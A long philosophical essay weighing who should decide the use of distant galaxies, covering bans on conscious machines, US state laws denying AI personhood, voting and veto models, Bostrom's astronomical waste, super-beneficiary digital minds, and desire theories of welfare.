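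*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) objects that Metzinger's argument rests on a category error, and describes him as arguing that conscious machines would cause an explosion of human-like suffering. He needs to show only a serious risk of one. Metzinger himself raises a bigger difficulty. The research needed to understand suffering may produce the first machines that suffer, and his ban would then block some of the work he wants people to fund.

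### Refusing to recognise them

American states have been legislating about digital minds quite differently. *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), an opinion piece by Tony Rost in The Regulatory Review, counts at least nine states where legislators have introduced or passed measures denying AI systems consciousness, legal personhood or moral status. As far as the latest available records show, the position in late 2026 is as follows.

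| State | What the law or bill does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, North Dakota, Utah | Denies AI legal personhood | Enacted in 2022, 2023 and 2024 |
| Tennessee | Excludes AI and machines from the legal meaning of "person" | Enacted in April 2026 |
| Oklahoma | Would deny AI personhood | Passed the House in March 2026, then stalled in the Senate |
| Ohio | Would declare AI nonsentient and deny it personhood | In a House committee since October 2025 |
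| Missouri | Would declare AI nonsentient | Pending in June 2026 |
| South Carolina, Washington | Would deny legal personhood to AI and other nonhuman things | Pending in June 2026 |

Orrick, a law firm, dates Tennessee's law to 23 April, and the bill tracker FastDemocracy records votes of 26 to 6 and 93 to 2, though The Regulatory Review still listed the bill as pending in June. PolicyRisk's *Oklahoma HB 3546* lists no step after the bill's placement on the Senate's agenda on 21 April. HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reported that by June the state had passed hardly any AI rules and the bill's sponsor was hoping to revive some of his ideas. FastDemocracy's *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood* shows hearings on the Ohio bill in October and November 2025 but no vote.

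All of these measures concern legal recognition, and none of them stops anyone from creating a digital mind. The most detailed is the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* (2025), under which an AI system could not marry, run a company or own property, and could not count as conscious for any purpose of state law. Its owner would have to supervise it and answer for the harm it caused. Under such a law, a builder could fill a galaxy with hedonium running on computers, and it would legally be the builder's property and not conscious.

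The sponsors were mostly concerned with liability and keeping humans in charge. According to Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026), Cody Maynard, who introduced the Oklahoma bill, said AI should have no more rights "than a hammer would" and worried that companies would blame it for car crashes. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) mentions chatbots running for office. The Washington bill started as a reaction to voters in the city of Everett giving a river legal rights. Its list of things that can't have legal status includes AI, weather, and astronomical objects, which would include galaxies.

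A New York law forbids chatbots from leading children to believe that they are human or alive, or that they experience human emotions, as Khaleej Times reported in October (*New York passes law restricting minors' use of AI chatbots*, 2026). The law doesn't stop anyone from making minds, and it doesn't settle whether a chatbot is one.

Someone who wants to forbid digital minds because she fears they will outvote humanity gets most of what she wants from a law that keeps them from ever becoming persons. But if she wants to forbid them for the minds' own sake, such a law may be worse for her than no law at all, because people can still make as many minds as they like, and the minds have no standing to complain. Metzinger's ban would suit her much better.

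### One veto each, or one vote each

In the strongest version of this view, each living person could veto any use of distant space. If one person in a million objected to some use, a population of ten billion would include 10,000 objectors, any one of whom could stop it. An even chance that nobody objects would require objectors to be as rare as one person in about 14 billion. The veto would rule out hedonium, but presumably also casinos, cattle ranches, churches and string quartets.

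Some people, including whoever wants to build there, would also object to leaving a galaxy empty. If leaving it empty requires everyone's consent too, people may neither build there nor leave it empty. If only building requires consent, people who want wilderness get everything they want without having to persuade anyone.

Objectors could trade their vetoes for galaxies. If each of the 10,000 sincere objectors wanted a thousand galaxies, the builder would give up ten million, or 1% of the model's total. But anybody can claim to object, and if all ten billion people demanded a tenth of a galaxy each, the builder would have only his own tenth left to build on. Dworkin's theory leads to the same equal division in a much more pleasant way.

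It makes sense for people to have a veto over what is their own. A patient can refuse an operation even if every doctor recommends it, because the body is hers. A galaxy on the far side of the reachable universe isn't the gardener's in that way, so she would have to show some comparable stake in it to justify a veto.

Majority rule lets more happen, but as Forethought warns, it also lets a majority ban what a minority values most. Everyone can lose this way if each group is in the minority on a different practice. Suppose three groups of equal size each want one practice in their own galaxies: hedonium, digital minds that write novels, or humans with redesigned bodies. Each group values its own practice at 1 and each of the others at −0.1. If all three go ahead, everyone gets 0.8. If people vote on the practices one at a time, each ban passes by two to one and everyone gets 0. All three groups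 would vote for a package that allowed everything, so the outcome depends heavily on who writes the question. The package is better only if the dislike is mild. If each group valued each of the others' practices at −0.6, allowing everything would leave everyone at −0.2, and they would be right to prefer the bans.

Requiring a larger majority would protect all three practices in the mild case, since none of the bans has more than two-thirds support. It would not protect the hedonium builder if he is one person in a hundred and the other 99 oppose him. To protect him, a constitution would have to prevent any majority from banning hedonium, as it would for worship and speech, and Hart's reasons for protecting worship and speech hardly apply to hedonium.

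A vote might still be worth respecting as a judgement. Forethought distinguishes procedures that try to give people what they want from procedures that pool their best guesses about what is right. Suppose 10,000 people vote on whether hedonium is a desecration. If they judge independently and each has a 51% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If each has a 49% chance instead, the majority will be wrong about 98% of the time. Forethought also expects that some people would vote to show which side they are on, and those votes wouldn't be judgements about hedonium.

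### How long a limit should last

According to The Regulatory Review, none of the state laws and bills expires or provides for scientific review. In a survey of 582 AI researchers that Rost cites, the median estimate was a 25 to 30% chance that AI systems will have some kind of inner experience within a decade. A permanent declaration that they are nonsentient therefore has a fair chance of becoming false while in force. Rost would have these laws expire after a set period, such as ten years, unless legislators renewed them, or require a review if a body such as the US National Academies reported that the science had changed. He cites Britain's standing committee on animal sentience, which he says advises Parliament as the science changes.

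Metzinger's proposed ban and Elvis and Milligan's proposed cap are both designed so that they can end. The ban runs until 2050, but a continuing review of the evidence could end it early, narrow it or extend it. Elvis and Milligan would let people lift the cap once they had a stable economy or a reliable way of stopping growth whenever they chose.

Temporary limits would put very few galaxies out of reach. If probes could leave today, waiting until 2050 would lose about 70 galaxies out of 20 billion, and waiting a million years would lose three million, or 0.015%. The builder could accept either delay and still get almost everything he hoped for, whereas a permanent ban on hedonium would leave him with his next-best plan. But a delay works only if everyone waits. A single government that left the Outer Space Treaty could launch a year later, and its probes might reach most of the galaxies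 before anyone else had finished deliberating.

Regular reviews also favour the builder. His opponents have to win every review, because if they lose once, people can't undo what he builds. Suppose voters reconsider a ban every ten years, with a 5% chance of repeal each time. The ban has a 60% chance of lasting a century but a 0.6% chance of lasting a thousand years. Someone who wants a galaxy to stay wild for a billion years can't rely on a ban that voters keep reconsidering. She could ask for a rule that makes irreversible steps harder to approve than reversible ones, or that opens only a small part of space at each review.

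Once the first probes launch, people may have no real way to review the rules for distant galaxies. Those rules would have to be built into whatever runs the probes. Amendments sent at the speed of light would take billions of years to reach the farthest settlements, and those sent late enough would never arrive. The living could therefore keep a limit open to review by holding back the probes. Launching them would mean choosing rules for people and machines that might never hear of a change.

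It is doubtful that the living have the right to set permanent limits. Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison in 1789 that the earth belongs to the living, and that every law naturally expires after 19 years, his estimate of how long a generation stays in the majority. That figure would make a poor rule for nature reserves, but the principle does apply to limits on distant space. The living may restrict its use partly because a decision made in their name needs their consent. A century later, decisions will be made in other people's names and will need those people's consent instead. The argument about irreversible steps still holds, but it gives each generation a reason to delay them, not a right to forbid them forever. Permission to build raises the same problem, because if today's voters let the builder fill a billion galaxies with hedonium, they decide the matter for everyone who comes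 later.

Elvis and Milligan expect that later generations will care about different places, and doubt that anyone could persuade them to treat a fixed list of places as sacred. Protecting places by force doesn't seem to last either. Their example is the Belovezhskaya pushcha, an ancient forest that survived the twentieth century because Soviet planners could overrule anyone who wanted to use it. Now that the Soviet Union is gone, much of the forest is at risk.

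If the gardener lives for the few thousand years she hopes for, she may still be there to defend her ban, and the wishes of the dead will matter less than who else can vote. A law that denies personhood to digital minds could then be unusually hard to repeal, because those with the strongest reason to oppose it could not vote while it was in force.

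## The case for putting the future inhabitants first

The people who will live in distant galaxies can't vote on limits or bargain over them, because they don't exist yet. Some philosophers still think their lives matter most. If a galaxy could hold vast numbers of happy people, what happens there matters mainly for their sake, and the distaste of ten billion people on Earth counts for very little.

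This gives the builder a better argument than his own ambition, which Dworkin's filter excluded as an external preference. He can say that he speaks for the inhabitants, and that their wish to enjoy their own lives is plainly a personal preference.

### Ten trillion lives a second

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated how many lives humanity forgoes by leaving just the nearby part of space, the Virgo Supercluster, unused. It has about 10¹³ stars. If an average star can support ten billion biological humans, the supercluster can hold 10²³ of them, and more than ten trillion potential lives are lost with every second of delay. The number would be far larger for digital minds. Bostrom cites an estimate that a computer powered by one star could perform 10⁴² operations a second. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷, so each star could run 10²⁵ human-like minds.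 The whole supercluster could then support 10³⁸ lives a century, or roughly 10²⁹ a second.

Even on the lower estimate, a single star would have as many inhabitants as there are people on Earth. Suppose everyone alive minds these inhabitants as much as the gardener minds hedonium, so that each person loses 0.1 on a scale where one fully satisfied life scores 1. Their total loss would be a billion, and a tenth of one star's population would make up for it. If they minded 10,000 times as much, making up for their loss would take the populations of a thousand of the Milky Way's 250 billion stars.

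The calculation assumes that the new lives would be worth living, which Bostrom thinks likely in any civilisation able to settle the supercluster. It also assumes that a happy life counts the same no matter how many others there are or when it takes place. One needn't be a utilitarian to accept this, since someone who values friendship, noble character and beauty can add those up across people too.

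Because galaxies last for billions of years, Bostrom reckoned that raising the chance of eventual settlement by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years, so he saw no need to hurry. By Ord's figures, a delay that long would put 30 million galaxies out of reach, only 0.15% of the total. If a long moratorium made settlement safer, someone who cares only about the future inhabitants could therefore accept it, including the one Metzinger proposed on conscious machines, but would see a permanent ban as a disaster.

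### Minds that get more from a star

The inhabitants might also get far more wellbeing out of each star than humans would. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, call a being a "super-beneficiary" if it is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into wellbeing, and they think people may be able to build one. Nozick had imagined such a creature, the "utility monster", as an objection to utilitarianism, which seems to require everyone else to sacrifice themselves to it.

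They list nine ways to do it, several of which concern how much life the same resources can support. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. Fast hardware could also fit thousands of years of experience into one calendar year. Other ways concern the quality of experience. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal matters nearly as much, so evolution may have made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures. Engineers could design minds whose pleasures were as intense as the worst torments. They could also design minds that were very easy to please, such as one that wanted only for at least fourteen stars to exist.

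People who reject both pleasure and desire as measures of a good life still face the same conclusion, because digital minds might also have deeper friendships and greater achievements. The best inhabitants probably wouldn't have human-sized minds either. The best use of a star is a huge number of tiny minds if wellbeing grows more slowly than the resources needed to build a bigger mind, and a few giant minds if it grows faster. Human-sized minds would be best only by coincidence, so the impartial view is unlikely to favour a human cosmos.

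*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that Shulman and Bostrom seem to conflate how much each digital mind would gain with how many digital minds there will be. They define super-beneficiaries as individuals who gain more than any human could, but one of their reasons for expecting such individuals is that digital minds will be very numerous. A single mind that would gain a thousand times as much as I would from a loaf of bread has a strong claim to it. A thousand ordinary minds might together have as strong a claim, but only if they exist. Before anyone makes them, their number matters only if it is good to make happy people.

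### Minds nobody has made, and minds that exist

Suppose the living forbid digital minds before anyone has made one. The ban disappoints anyone who wanted to build one, but it deprives no digital mind of anything, because none exist yet. Whether anything else is lost depends on a question philosophers have debated for decades.

Jan Narveson gave the person-affecting answer in 1973, writing that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". On a strict version of this view, we owe nothing to people who will never exist, so an empty galaxy is no loss, and we ought not to create digital minds if doing so would harm the living. The philosopher Nicholas Agar has argued that humans have this kind of reason to refuse, because beings with greater moral claims than ours might be entitled to everything we have.

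On the impartial answer, we have a reason to create someone if they would have a wonderful life. If so, the ban could lose nearly all the value the future could hold. Given Ord's estimate of about 10²² stars, it could prevent a population of 10³² people at any one time, even without counting digital minds.

Shulman and Bostrom point out that a strict person-affecting view gives us no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations, and they expect most people to reject the view on those grounds. Almost any large policy changes who meets whom and when they conceive, so it changes who is born. Few people alive in 2200 will be able to say that our climate policy made them worse off, because under a different policy most of them would never have existed.

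A compromise would give living people extra weight without ignoring everyone else, but this would help the objectors less than one might expect. If each living person's loss counted a million times as much as a possible person's gain, the inhabitants of 100,000 stars would still outweigh ten billion gardeners. Some philosophers instead hold that we have strong reasons not to create miserable lives but no reason to create happy ones. This view supports people who would forbid digital minds for fear that they will suffer, but it gives much less support to the gardener, who objects to hedonium because it would be happy and nothing else.

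Bostrom adds that distant galaxies can still matter on the person-affecting view, because some people alive today might survive to use them. They might use the resources to expand their minds and live for billions of subjective years, and he sees no clear reason why the benefit must level off. If he is right, the living may be much harder to satisfy than the gardener, and 25 stars each may be far too few.

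Once digital minds exist, the argument about possible people no longer matters. Suppose a trillion of them live in a distant galaxy, writing novels and falling in love, and the gardener wants someone to switch them off. Her preference is external, while their wish to go on living is personal. A utilitarian would say their interests outweigh hers, Dworkin's filter would exclude her preference, and the person-affecting view would count the minds because they already exist. This case makes the American laws that deny AI legal standing look especially bad.

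A ban on new minds would be a loss to any existing mind that wanted to make one, such as a digital novelist who wanted to copy herself. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that humans could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a reactor. Societies would surely limit this, perhaps by requiring parents to deposit enough money to support each child. If people could copy themselves, each person's copies might have to share one vote. Rules that would be fair to humans with these powers could be fair to digital minds too.

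### Keeping a share for humans

Putting the inhabitants first could be dangerous for everyone now alive. A simple utilitarian who shared the world with super-beneficiaries would give them everything and let humanity perish once it was no longer useful. Shulman and Bostrom show that even ordinary principles could lead in that direction. If a government paid everybody an equal basic income and digital minds qualified, each payment could shrink as digital minds multiplied, until humans couldn't live on it. If the government instead tried to give everyone an equal benefit, it would have to choose between a day of life for a human and a year for a digital mind.

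They suggest giving super-beneficiaries 99.99% of all resources and humans 0.01%. A total utilitarian would think this split 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything, and they estimate that from an ordinary human perspective it might be at least 90% as good as keeping everything. Humans would get far more than under the satiable-share compromise. In the model, 0.01% is 100,000 galaxies, or about 2.5 million stars for each of ten billion people. Humans could keep many galaxies wild and the nearest hundred free of hedonium. But the 90% estimate holds only if humans care mainly about what they themselves receive, so it doesn't apply to someone who can't bear hedonium anywhere.

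The harder problem is keeping humanity's share once digital minds vastly outnumber humans. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to uphold the arrangement and pass it on to the minds they design. They compare humanity's position to that of the elderly, white rhinos and the British royal family, whom societies support at considerable expense.

Designing minds to consent in advance is uncomfortable. Many people would object if parents genetically engineered their children to be loyal. Shulman and Bostrom reply that programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences, since there may be no natural default. A well-designed mind might also respect humanity's share without suppressing any deeper wish to take it. Such a design would reassure people who fear being outvoted, but not those who fear that someone will build minds to enjoy servitude.

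### Hedonium as an inhabitant

Hedonium is a poor example of an inhabitant whose interests should come first. Unlike a digital novelist, it may have no plans or desires that switching it off would frustrate. A hedonist would still regret the lost pleasure, but someone who thinks wellbeing consists in getting what one wants might see no loss.

Hedonium may not even be conscious. Shulman and Bostrom cite work suggesting that extremely simple systems would be conscious under many theories of consciousness. Hedonium takes few resources to make because it is so simple, but that also means its consciousness depends on whether those theories are right. If they are wrong, the builder will have filled a billion galaxies with machinery that feels nothing.

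This gives him a reason of his own to change his plans. He thinks blissful musicians are 90% as valuable per star as hedonium, assuming both are conscious. If he is 95% sure that the musicians would be conscious and 80% sure that hedonium would be, the expected values are 0.855 for the musicians and 0.8 for hedonium, so he should make musicians. Hedonium has the higher expected value only if he thinks it is more than 90% as likely to be conscious as the musicians. Someone who puts the inhabitants first can therefore want to fill the galaxies but avoid hedonium, even if he gives no weight to the gardener's disgust.

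### A billion galaxies of the same experience

There may also be an impartial reason to avoid repetition. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by MacAskill developed with the philosopher Christian Tarsney, compares a world of very different, excellent lives with an equally large world in which everyone is a copy of the best-off person in the first. Most standard theories imply that the world of copies is better. Raising everyone in the varied world to the best-off person's level would be better for them, and then replacing them with copies of that person would change nothing that matters under those theories. MacAskill thinks the varied world is better. He also suspects that most of us, given an extraordinarily long life, would prefer many different wonderful experiences to endlessly reliving the best one, even if we could never get bored.

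He pictures all possible kinds of experience as a colour wheel. Each happy experience lights its own point and a small area around it, but each further copy adds less light. In a simplified version with nine squares, endless copies of one experience can light at most six, while a varied world can light all nine. Unhappy experiences count against a world in a similar way.

For small numbers, MacAskill wants the theory to behave almost like total utilitarianism. He suggests that it might take trillions of trillions of trillions of copies, or about 10³⁶, to get halfway to the limit for one kind. At Bostrom's 10²⁵ minds per star, the builder would reach that number with 100 billion stars, less than half of the Milky Way. On the curve x/(x + 1), from MacAskill's simplified version, ten galaxies of hedonium would get the builder 96% of the way to the limit, and the other 999,999,990 would add only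 4%.

Under this theory, some bans would also sacrifice much less value. MacAskill thinks a nearly ideal future might contain trillions of trillions of different forms of life or experience, so giving up any single one would lose almost nothing. A builder who accepted this could promise never to make the experience that most offends the gardener. But he would sacrifice more by giving up every kind of mindless pleasure, and a ban on all digital minds might rule out most of the valuable forms. Galaxies left wild would add no value. The theory gives the gardener a reason to oppose a single repeated experience, but she might still loathe a universe with a trillion kinds of hedonium.

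Bostrom anticipated part of this in 2003. He allowed that diversity might be one component of value and that more people might add less and less of it, but argued that the waste would still be enormous if some other significant component kept growing with the population. For example, a builder who thought diversity made up a tenth of value and total happiness the rest would still want to fill every galaxy.

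Readers on the forum where MacAskill announced the draft were divided. Paolo Lammens argued that variety matters only because people enjoy it, so adding it to a measure of everyone's happiness counts it twice. Tobias Häberli objected that, under the theory, a deep and happy life could add almost no value to the world if enough similar people lived elsewhere. Torture could likewise add almost no badness if enough similar torture already existed, though it would be just as bad for the victim. MacAskill calls this the "cheap suffering" problem and considers the treatment of very bad worlds the strongest argument against his theory. These results are especially awkward for anyone who wants to put the inhabitants first, because the billionth copy of a person enjoys her life as much as the first did.

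### If the impartial view is wrong

The objectors can reply that we may have no reason to create happy people. The builder might answer that even a small chance that the impartial view is right is enough. If he puts that chance at one in a million, 10³² possible people still count as 10²⁶, far more than ten billion gardeners. But the same reasoning would give the galaxies to any theory with bigger numbers at stake, however unlikely the theory was. Forethought lists this kind of fanaticism among the most counterintuitive implications of total utilitarianism. Shulman and Bostrom think a more plausible way to handle moral uncertainty is to set aside at least some resources for existing humans, even if we think it would probably be better to spend everything on super-beneficiaries.

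MacAskill also warns that we have almost no idea what the best futures would look like, and that committing to one vision now would be a great mistake. This warning applies to both the builder's hedonium and the gardener's ban.

The objectors can add that few people hold the impartial view, and ask why everyone else should defer to those few. The builder might reply that the inhabitants would overwhelmingly agree with him once they existed. But any group could claim the support of people it planned to create. A church could fill a galaxy with believers, and the collector could fill one with admirers of his collection. The inhabitants' approval therefore can't help decide whether anyone should create them, though their happiness may be a reason to do so.

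### The neighbours who like paperclips

Even a builder who is certain of his view has reasons not to override everyone else. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) starts from the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns everything, including people, into paperclips. He notes that, in theory, a powerful enough utilitarian would similarly turn human bodies into hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, because bodies produce pleasure very inefficiently. Carlsmith thinks most people's ethics are "nicer" than this, because they give some weight to what other agents want, even when what they want is pointless.

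Carlsmith imagines a group of kind, law-abiding people whose main hobby is making paperclips. A liberal society would let them fill their own garages with paperclips, and he calls the wish to stop them a "meddling preference". He then supposes that they prosper legally until most of the future's resources go into paperclips, while everyone else keeps a large and secure backyard. He would think this a catastrophic waste, but he considers it very different from killing people and taking their property, and more like one country beating another to uninhabited land. He says distant galaxies are not "ours" in any meaningful sense.

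On this view, the gardener and the builder shouldn't treat each other as invaders just because she wants to leave empty galaxies empty and he wants to fill them. Neither may interfere with what the other already has. Owners' freedom is also limited, since Carlsmith wouldn't let people torture digital minds in their backyards, just as he wouldn't let them torture children there. He is unusually open to tolerating agents that may not be conscious, but he wants to respect their preferences, so his argument protects the hedonium's owner more clearly than the hedonium.

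A utilitarian can accept this respect for boundaries as a policy that tends to produce better results, but not as a basic principle. Carlsmith points out that secure boundaries save the resources people would otherwise waste on conflict, and that tolerant societies attract talent, as when European scientists joined the Manhattan Project instead of working for the Nazis. People also make biased calculations, especially when the answer gives them more power, so they may do more good by following rules than by judging each case for themselves.

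The builder should take the risk of conflict very seriously. Moorhouse and MacAskill see no reason why people with correct moral views would be more likely to win a conflict. In the model, each percentage point of risk that he loses everything is as bad for him as losing ten million galaxies. He would gain by setting aside a million galaxies, one for each kind of wish the living have, if this lowered the risk by just over a tenth of a percentage point. He would lose 10% by obeying a ban on hedonium, since he could make musicians instead. He should still obey if defying the ban would add more than ten percentage points to the risk. Only a ban on settling the galaxies at all would leave him with nothing to lose by fighting.

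This kind of restraint depends on other people being able to cause the builder trouble. Carlsmith notes that many of the practical benefits of tolerance arise between parties of roughly comparable power. If the builder became strong enough to ignore everyone else, he would no longer have a practical reason to keep his promises, so the living would need to make their agreement hard to break while he still needed them.

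## Whether a distant galaxy can make a living person worse off

In the model, hedonium in other people's galaxies subtracts up to 0.1 from the gardener's satisfaction. That number could measure how strongly she prefers a universe without hedonium, or how much worse her own life goes if hedonium exists. If hedonium harms ten billion gardeners, they may have a claim to compensation, and their losses should be weighed against the happiness of the galaxies' inhabitants. If events in distant galaxies can't affect their welfare, there is nothing to compensate them for. They could still argue that making hedonium is wrong, just as people object to torture in a foreign prison, usually without claiming that it makes their own lives worse.

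Even Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is about 2.5 million light years away. If the gardener lives for a few thousand years, she will die long before anyone can build there, let alone send back news, so she can know only what the builders plan.

Under hedonism about welfare, the hedonium therefore can't harm the gardener unless the thought of it upsets her. The answer is less obvious under the desire theory.

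### Parfit's stranger

The desire theory of welfare holds that a person's life goes well to the extent that her desires are satisfied. Lukas (2010), in *Desire Satisfactionism and the Problem of Irrelevant Desires*, defends the simplest version, in which each satisfied desire adds its strength to the value of a life and each frustrated desire subtracts it. A desire is satisfied if what the person wants is the case, whether or not she ever finds out.

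Desire theory is attractive because it explains how things we never learn about can harm us. In an example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, a businessman is happy because he thinks his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, but they are all pretending. Many people think his life is going badly. A hedonist can't easily explain why, but a desire theorist can say that he wanted real love and didn't get it. Joel Feinberg imagined a woman who spends thirty years building an institution. A month before her death it collapses and she is disgraced, but her friends hide this from her. It seems plausible that the collapse made her life worse.

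If unseen events on Earth can harm us, perhaps unseen events in another galaxy can too. Derek Parfit's best-known example makes this hard to believe. He meets a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease, and strongly wants him to be cured. They never meet again, and Parfit never learns that the stranger later recovers. The simple theory implies that the recovery made Parfit's life better, which Parfit thought was a good reason to reject the theory. Philosophers call such desires remote. Other examples are wanting the number of atoms in the universe to be prime, or wanting a distant star to have a certain chemical composition.

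Lukas accepts that Parfit benefits from the stranger's recovery. He thinks we have so many strong desires about our meals, jobs, families and itches that we mistake the tiny benefit of fulfilling one mild wish about a stranger for no benefit. Yu (2022), in *Hidden Desires*, finds this incomplete. Suppose Parfit forms a strong desire about every stranger he meets, and they all recover. He still doesn't seem to gain much, though on Lukas's account he should gain a great deal.

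Yu's explanation is that people who want something usually also want to know whether it has happened. If Parfit's wish for the cure has a strength of 5 and his wish to know has a strength of 3, an unseen recovery leaves him only 2 better off. Yu admits that this doesn't fully solve the problem, because someone may want people in future centuries to flourish much more than she wants to know whether they will. The same could easily be true of objections to distant hedonium.

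### A commuter, a campaigner and a believer

Many desire theorists would prefer to exclude remote desires, but their proposals for doing so give different results for different objectors. Suppose the builder fills a distant galaxy with hedonium that runs on computers, and three people would oppose this. The first is a commuter who once heard about hedonium on the radio, disliked the idea and forgot it by lunchtime. The second is a campaigner who has spent forty years trying to keep space wild. The third is a believer whose religion forbids artificial minds.

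| Which desires count | Commuter | Campaigner | Believer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | Very slightly worse off | Much worse off | Worse off, by as much as she minds |
| Those that can't come true without her | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Those whose outcome she is aware of | Worse off only if she knows | Worse off only if she knows | Worse off only if she knows |
| Those that are central aims of her life | Unaffected | Worse off | Worse off only if stopping such minds is her mission |
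| Those she has for her own sake | Unaffected | Worse off if she wants success for herself | Probably unaffected |

The philosopher Mark Overvold proposed counting only desires that can't come true unless the person exists at the time. Galaxies can stay wild without the campaigner, so her desire that they do doesn't count, despite her forty years of effort. The believer's wish never to make an artificial mind herself does count, but the builder can't frustrate it. One problem with this test is that it excludes too much. Yu repeats Chris Heathwood's example of a sports fan who seems to benefit when her team wins the championship, although it could have won without her.

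Parfit suggested counting only desires about one's own life, but Lukas shows that a remote desire can easily be reworded to fit. Parfit's desire that the stranger recover could become a desire to live in a world where the stranger recovers. The campaigner could say that she wants to live in a universe whose galaxies stay wild, and the commuter could say something similar. A defender of the test would have to explain why these desires aren't really about their own lives, and Lukas knows of no plausible explanation.

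*Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* also argues that Parfit's restriction misidentifies the problem, and requires awareness instead. On this view, someone who wants the number of atoms in the universe to be prime doesn't benefit if it is, because that fact never affects her experience. On one of Heathwood's theories, belief is enough, even if it is false. The campaigner would then be harmed as much by believing a false rumour of hedonium as by learning of the real thing, and a convincing lie that there was none would protect her completely.

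Yu offers a counterexample to every version of the awareness test. Two businessmen want love and respect, but only one has them, and neither has any opinion about whether he does. The life of the man who has them seems better, even though he isn't aware of having them. Barrett (2025), in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, thinks awareness is a separate issue, because even hearing that the stranger had recovered wouldn't seem to make Parfit better off.

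The central-aims test fits ordinary judgements more closely. James Griffin contrasted wanting a stranger on a train to succeed with wanting his children to prosper, because the success of his own life depended on how his children fared. T. M. Scanlon allowed that the chemistry of a distant star might affect the welfare of an astronomer who had devoted her life to a theory about it. The campaigner resembles the astronomer, and so does the believer if she has made it her mission to stop anyone from making artificial minds. But her religion may require only that she not make them herself.

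Lukas doubts that a stranger's cure would benefit Parfit just because Parfit had made it his mission. He imagines that Parfit adopts this goal, encourages the stranger, and then dies while enrolling in medical school. Years later, the stranger takes his medicine because he remembers Parfit's words, and he is cured. If the cure did nothing for Parfit when he merely hoped for it, Lukas can't see why it should benefit him when he had made it his goal.

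But a few kind words are a poor comparison with forty years of work. If the builder fills the galaxies, much of what the campaigner gave up was for nothing, and Judy's case suggests that this can make a life go worse. The difference between the campaigner and the commuter might also be one of degree. *Well-being and the problem of unstable desires* defends theories on which a desire matters more the longer someone has held it and the stronger it is on average.

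Her defeat would still come millions of years after her death. Leonardo wanted humans to fly, and Griffin thought a theory had probably gone badly wrong if it said the Wright brothers benefited Leonardo centuries later. Heathwood has proposed counting a desire only if the person still has it when it is fulfilled, which would exclude the campaigner's desire. Lukas objects that this would also exclude a parent's wish for his children to flourish after he dies. The question remains open, and *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being* offers a new account of when people benefit if their desires and the things they desire don't overlap in time.

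Under Barrett's own test, a desire counts towards someone's welfare only if they want the thing for their own sake. A father might want his daughter to win an award for her sake or for his own, and only the second desire counts towards his welfare. The believer presumably wants the prohibition kept for God's sake, and the campaigner may want the galaxies left alone for no one's sake. If so, neither desire counts. If the campaigner also wants her life's work to succeed for her own sake, that desire does count, so a vain campaigner could lose more welfare than a selfless one. This may be true of welfare, but it would be an odd basis for deciding whom to compensate.

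The campaigner has the best claim of the three to have suffered a loss. But if the builder has also spent forty years on his project, a ban could make his life go worse in the same way, so their devotion is no reason to favor one over the other. Either loss affects one life, which is very little compared with the welfare of a galaxy's inhabitants, if it has any.

### Existence value and counting twice

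Economists have a similar dispute about places on Earth. In 1967, John Krutilla introduced the idea of existence value, the value a person places on something existing, apart from any use of it. Carson (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, gives the example of someone who would give something up to protect a wilderness that she, and perhaps everyone else, will never visit. People's purchases generally don't reveal such values.

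Cost-benefit analysis compares what people would pay for a project with what it costs, and it can include these values alongside ordinary uses. Hart and Latacz-Lohmann connect this practice with what Amartya Sen called "definitional egoism", which resembles Lukas's decision to count every desire. If the campaigner gave up half her stars to keep a galaxy wild, most people would call it a sacrifice, but the analysis would treat it as a purchase for her own benefit.

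Another objection would apply even if existence value were a real part of welfare. Milgrom (1993), in *Is Sympathy an Economic Value?*, argued that analysts should add up what people would pay for their own benefit, but not what they would pay out of concern for others. Michael Hanemann replied that a value based on altruism is as legitimate as any other. Bergstrom (2004), in *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society*, shows how counting altruistic values can go wrong.

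Alice and Bob share a flat and could rent a larger one, with a study for her and a lounge for him, for an extra $250 a month. Each would pay $100 for their own room and, because they are fond of each other, $50 for the other to have theirs. If they moved and split the extra rent, each would pay $125 for a room worth $100 to them. Each would be $25 worse off and sorry that the other was too, even though the benefits seem to total $300, which would apparently justify the move.

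The mistake was to count Alice's pleasure in Bob's lounge but not her regret about his share of the rent. Since each values the other's gains and losses at half their own, counting both raises the benefits from $200 to $300 and the cost from $250 to $375, so moving is still a bad idea. They should move only if the extra rent is below $200, which is the same answer they would get if they ignored their concern for each other.

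An analyst therefore double counts when people care about others' welfare as those others see it, and the analyst includes their sympathy with the people who gain but not with the people who pay. Bergstrom reports that if people care only about others' safety, the right measure of benefits lies between the total with altruism and the total without it. Dworkin's charge of double counting was a different complaint, that officials would fail to treat people as equals.

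The same mistake is possible with a ban on hedonium. Suppose the gardener would give up four stars for the ban and the builder would need six to accept it, so it fails six to four. Ten neighbours have no view about hedonium, but each values the gardener's and the builder's gains and losses at a tenth of their own. If officials add only the neighbours' sympathy for the gardener, her side rises to eight and the ban passes. If they also add the sympathy for the builder, his side rises to twelve and the ban fails. If the neighbours cared only about the gardener, it would be accurate to count sympathy only for her, but Dworkin would object that their kindness was selective.

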